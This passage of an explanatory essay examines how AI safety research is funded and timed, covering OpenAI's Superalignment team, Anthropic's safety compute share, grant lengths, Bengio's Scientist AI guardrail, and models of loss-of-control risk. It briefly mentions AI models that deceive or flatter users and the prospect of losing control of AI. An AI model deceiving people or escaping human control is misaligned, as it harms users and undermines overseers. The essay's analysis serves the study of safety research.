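The promise, the resignations and the end of the team are documented, but how much compute the team received is less certain. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that the team never got close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. His report relied on about half a dozen unnamed people, and OpenAI didn't publish figures that would settle the matter.

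The number of staff who left is also alleged. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of future general AI and that only about 16 remained. He had left in April, before several of the departures. He also said some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

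OpenAI's Superalignment team may have lost its compute because of commercial pressure, as Leike suggested. But Sutskever had also voted to dismiss Altman six months before resigning, and a team that lost both its leaders might have closed even at a company with a longer funding horizon. Both leaders continued their work elsewhere, Leike at Anthropic and Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence, which he founded and which has since raised billions of dollars.

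### What companies spend on safety now

The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems used about 12 percent. The company published the estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to help the public follow what happens inside frontier AI companies.

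The 6 percent figure covers a single week and, as Gan points out, relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the total effort.

Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026 on compute that didn't serve paying customers. If all of that counted as research and the July week was typical, safety would have received 6 percent, or about $390 million in six months. That is more than ten times the first round of the UK's Alignment Project. But in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a far larger share, with at least a third of AI research budgets going to safety and ethical use.

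It is unclear how much of Anthropic's safety compute goes to slow research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists dated goals, including one to launch "moonshot" research projects. The company marked that goal complete in April 2026, after choosing two projects and starting work on them. It is easy to verify that a project has started, but this does not show how long the company will support it.

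Reliable figures for staff are scarcer. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. Publication counts are a poor substitute for staff figures. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify research from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind based on titles, but warns that DeepMind's results aren't directly comparable with the others' because a formal paper isn't equivalent to a post on a company's front page.

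### Grants for slower work

Researchers outside the companies depend mostly on charities and governments, whose typical grants are short.

| Funder | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that often supports individuals | Often tens of thousands of dollars | Usually up to a year |
| UK AI Security Institute, first systemic safety grants | Up to £200,000 | About a year |
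| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), 2025 call | About $40 million in total | Typically 6 to 24 months for a single project |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and more for larger projects | One to three years |
| Future of Life Institute, doctoral fellowships | Fees and about $40,000 a year | Five years |

If a researcher costs £150,000 a year including compute, the Alignment Project's largest grant (£1 million) pays for three people for a little over two years, and its smallest (£50,000) pays for one person for four months. Britain's research agency ARIA has budgeted £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which funds work on formal guarantees by many teams over several years.

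Most of these grants would suit an interpretability experiment or a new test for dangerous behaviour. A theorist who needs eight years would have to win four two-year grants in a row. After the first grant, if each renewal had an 80 percent chance of success, the theorist would have about a 51 percent chance of being funded for all eight years. This risk may not deter people much, since professors in Myers and Tham's survey would give up only a little money for a longer grant. But Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, so a researcher it turns down has few other sources for a similar sum.

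The longest grants in the table go to doctoral students. This gives young researchers time to try an unusual idea, but once they graduate they have to look for money one or two years at a time.

### Scientist AI and an unknown deadline

Nobody knows when AI will become dangerous enough to need the results of safety research. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend working on quick and slow projects at the same time, so that the best available result is ready whenever it is needed. They call this "anytime preparedness".

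Their own plan is for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The first product would be a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an AI agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if it was too high.

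Bengio and colleagues could build an early guardrail by retraining an existing language model, which should take much less time than developing a new kind of AI. They think the longer programme, training a system from scratch, would give much stronger assurances, because existing models learn to imitate people and pursue rewards, and either can lead to deception.

The quick guardrail project could give funders something to judge while they wait for the long-term design. But its success would be weak evidence for that design, because the guardrail would start from the kind of model the design is meant to replace. Funders could also like the guardrail so much that they pay to improve it and leave the slower programme short of money.

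Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to carry out the plan. It started with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences. Bengio expected this to pay for about eighteen months of basic research, so without new donations the money would run out around the end of 2026. The Gates Foundation has since become a donor.

The 2025 paper argues for the design without equations or a working system, so the case for the long-term version still rests on reasoning rather than experiments. The researchers want a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A non-profit with tens of millions of dollars can't train a frontier model, so it would need a government or a large company to provide the compute, even if its donors were willing to wait.

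### Is slow work pointless if general AI is near?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, spent many years on the theory of agents, funded by donors who didn't expect a product. In January 2024 it announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication, because it thought safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its team working on the theory of agents left later that year. MIRI's leaders changed course because of their own forecast of AI progress, not a deadline set by funders, but such a forecast can have the same effect on research as a short funding horizon.

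A safety theory that takes eight years to develop will be too late if general AI arrives in three, but nobody knows the arrival date, so slow work can still be worth choosing. If there is a 15 percent chance each year that general AI arrives and makes unfinished safety work useless, a two-year project has a 72 percent chance of finishing in time and an eight-year project has a 27 percent chance. With costs and other risks equal, the eight-year project is the better choice if its result would be at least 2.7 times as valuable.

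AI might also speed up the work. If AI agents made research five times as fast from the fourth year on, the last five years of the eight-year project would take only one. The project would then finish after four years, with a 52 percent chance of being in time.

The prospect of faster research with AI agents is also a reason to wait. A team that waited three years and then started with the same AI agents would finish after 4.6 years, with a 47 percent chance of being in time. Three years of early work would raise that chance by only five percentage points. The case for starting now is stronger if people have to do the early work, such as stating the problem precisely, before AI agents can help.

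Gan offers a different argument for acting early. The model covers an imagined eighteen months, from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. It assumes a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI in that time, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The danger in each month is:

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

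Here h is the danger of running the current model, k is the danger of moving to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k change as AI becomes more capable. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger in every later month, so a discovery is worth more the earlier it comes.

| When a discovery halves all later danger | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| Never | 75% |
| At the start | 50% |
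| Halfway to the most capable model, after a quarter of the danger has passed | 58% |
| After three-quarters of the danger has passed | 70% |

In the main scenario, a lab normally gives safety 5 percent of its compute. If it takes compute from customers to give safety about 15 percent throughout, the chance of losing control falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it instead gives safety about 26 percent at the start and returns to 5 percent once AI is 30 percent of the way to its final capability, the chance falls to 52 percent. Customers lose the same amount of service under both plans. The early plan works better because safety knowledge gained sooner protects more of the period, and because customers lose less from giving up compute while the lab has fewer chips and weaker models.

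The result could reverse if safety research became much more productive as models improved. In the main scenario, its productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the eighteen months, which is possible if AI takes over much of the research. The analysis also assumes that lessons from early models protect people just as well from later ones, and that safety research starts to help at once. A theory that needs eight years would add nothing within eighteen months, so the result favours quick safety work once that period begins, and slow work would have to start years earlier.

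Governments could also lengthen the time available. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a lab that does safety research first and then resumes development. Its compute keeps growing while it waits, so if it starts a year late, it could follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving more for safety. In one version, the lab spends seven and a half months on safety first, and its customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of service.

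These numbers depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. The scenario limits monthly risk and caps development at 30 months. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both conditions. Someone who expects only slow theoretical work to help would therefore want a much longer delay than someone who trusts current methods.

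### Which work AI can speed up

Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models judge how much of the work AI had done, so the result depends partly on AI's assessment of its own work.

Safety research can also be automated, at least when researchers can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that reduced all ten of the known failures they worked on in small, openly available models. The failures included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This comes close to the automated researcher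 that OpenAI's team hoped to build, but only for problems that people had already defined and learned to measure.

Choosing what to work on is harder. Another Anthropic study from August 2026, *TASTE* by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals in 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another person. Random guessing would average 50 percent and would reach 60 percent on 92 pairs about once in 25 attempts, so even the best model showed little sign of good judgment. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it.

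The experts could be wrong about some of the proposals, and a model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right. Finding out could take years, because the proposals' value depends on unfinished research. This delay also makes judgment hard to train. A developer can reward a model thousands of times a day for reducing sycophancy, but can't wait five years to reward it for choosing a good research programme.

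Automation may still shorten some work that has no score, provided a computer can check the answer. The AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP came with versions that a proof checker could verify. Once someone has defined what a safe system must never do, AI agents could write checkable proofs for formal guarantees too, which might cut many years of work to months. But a proof checker can't verify that the definition is the right one. In the theory of agents, much of the difficulty is deciding what it means for a system to have a goal or accept correction.

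AI agents might also help with definitions by quickly searching for cases where a proposed definition gives an absurd result. A person would still have to recognise the result as absurd, or write a test that detects it. Building a test often takes a year or two, which fits an ordinary grant even when developing the theory behind it doesn't.
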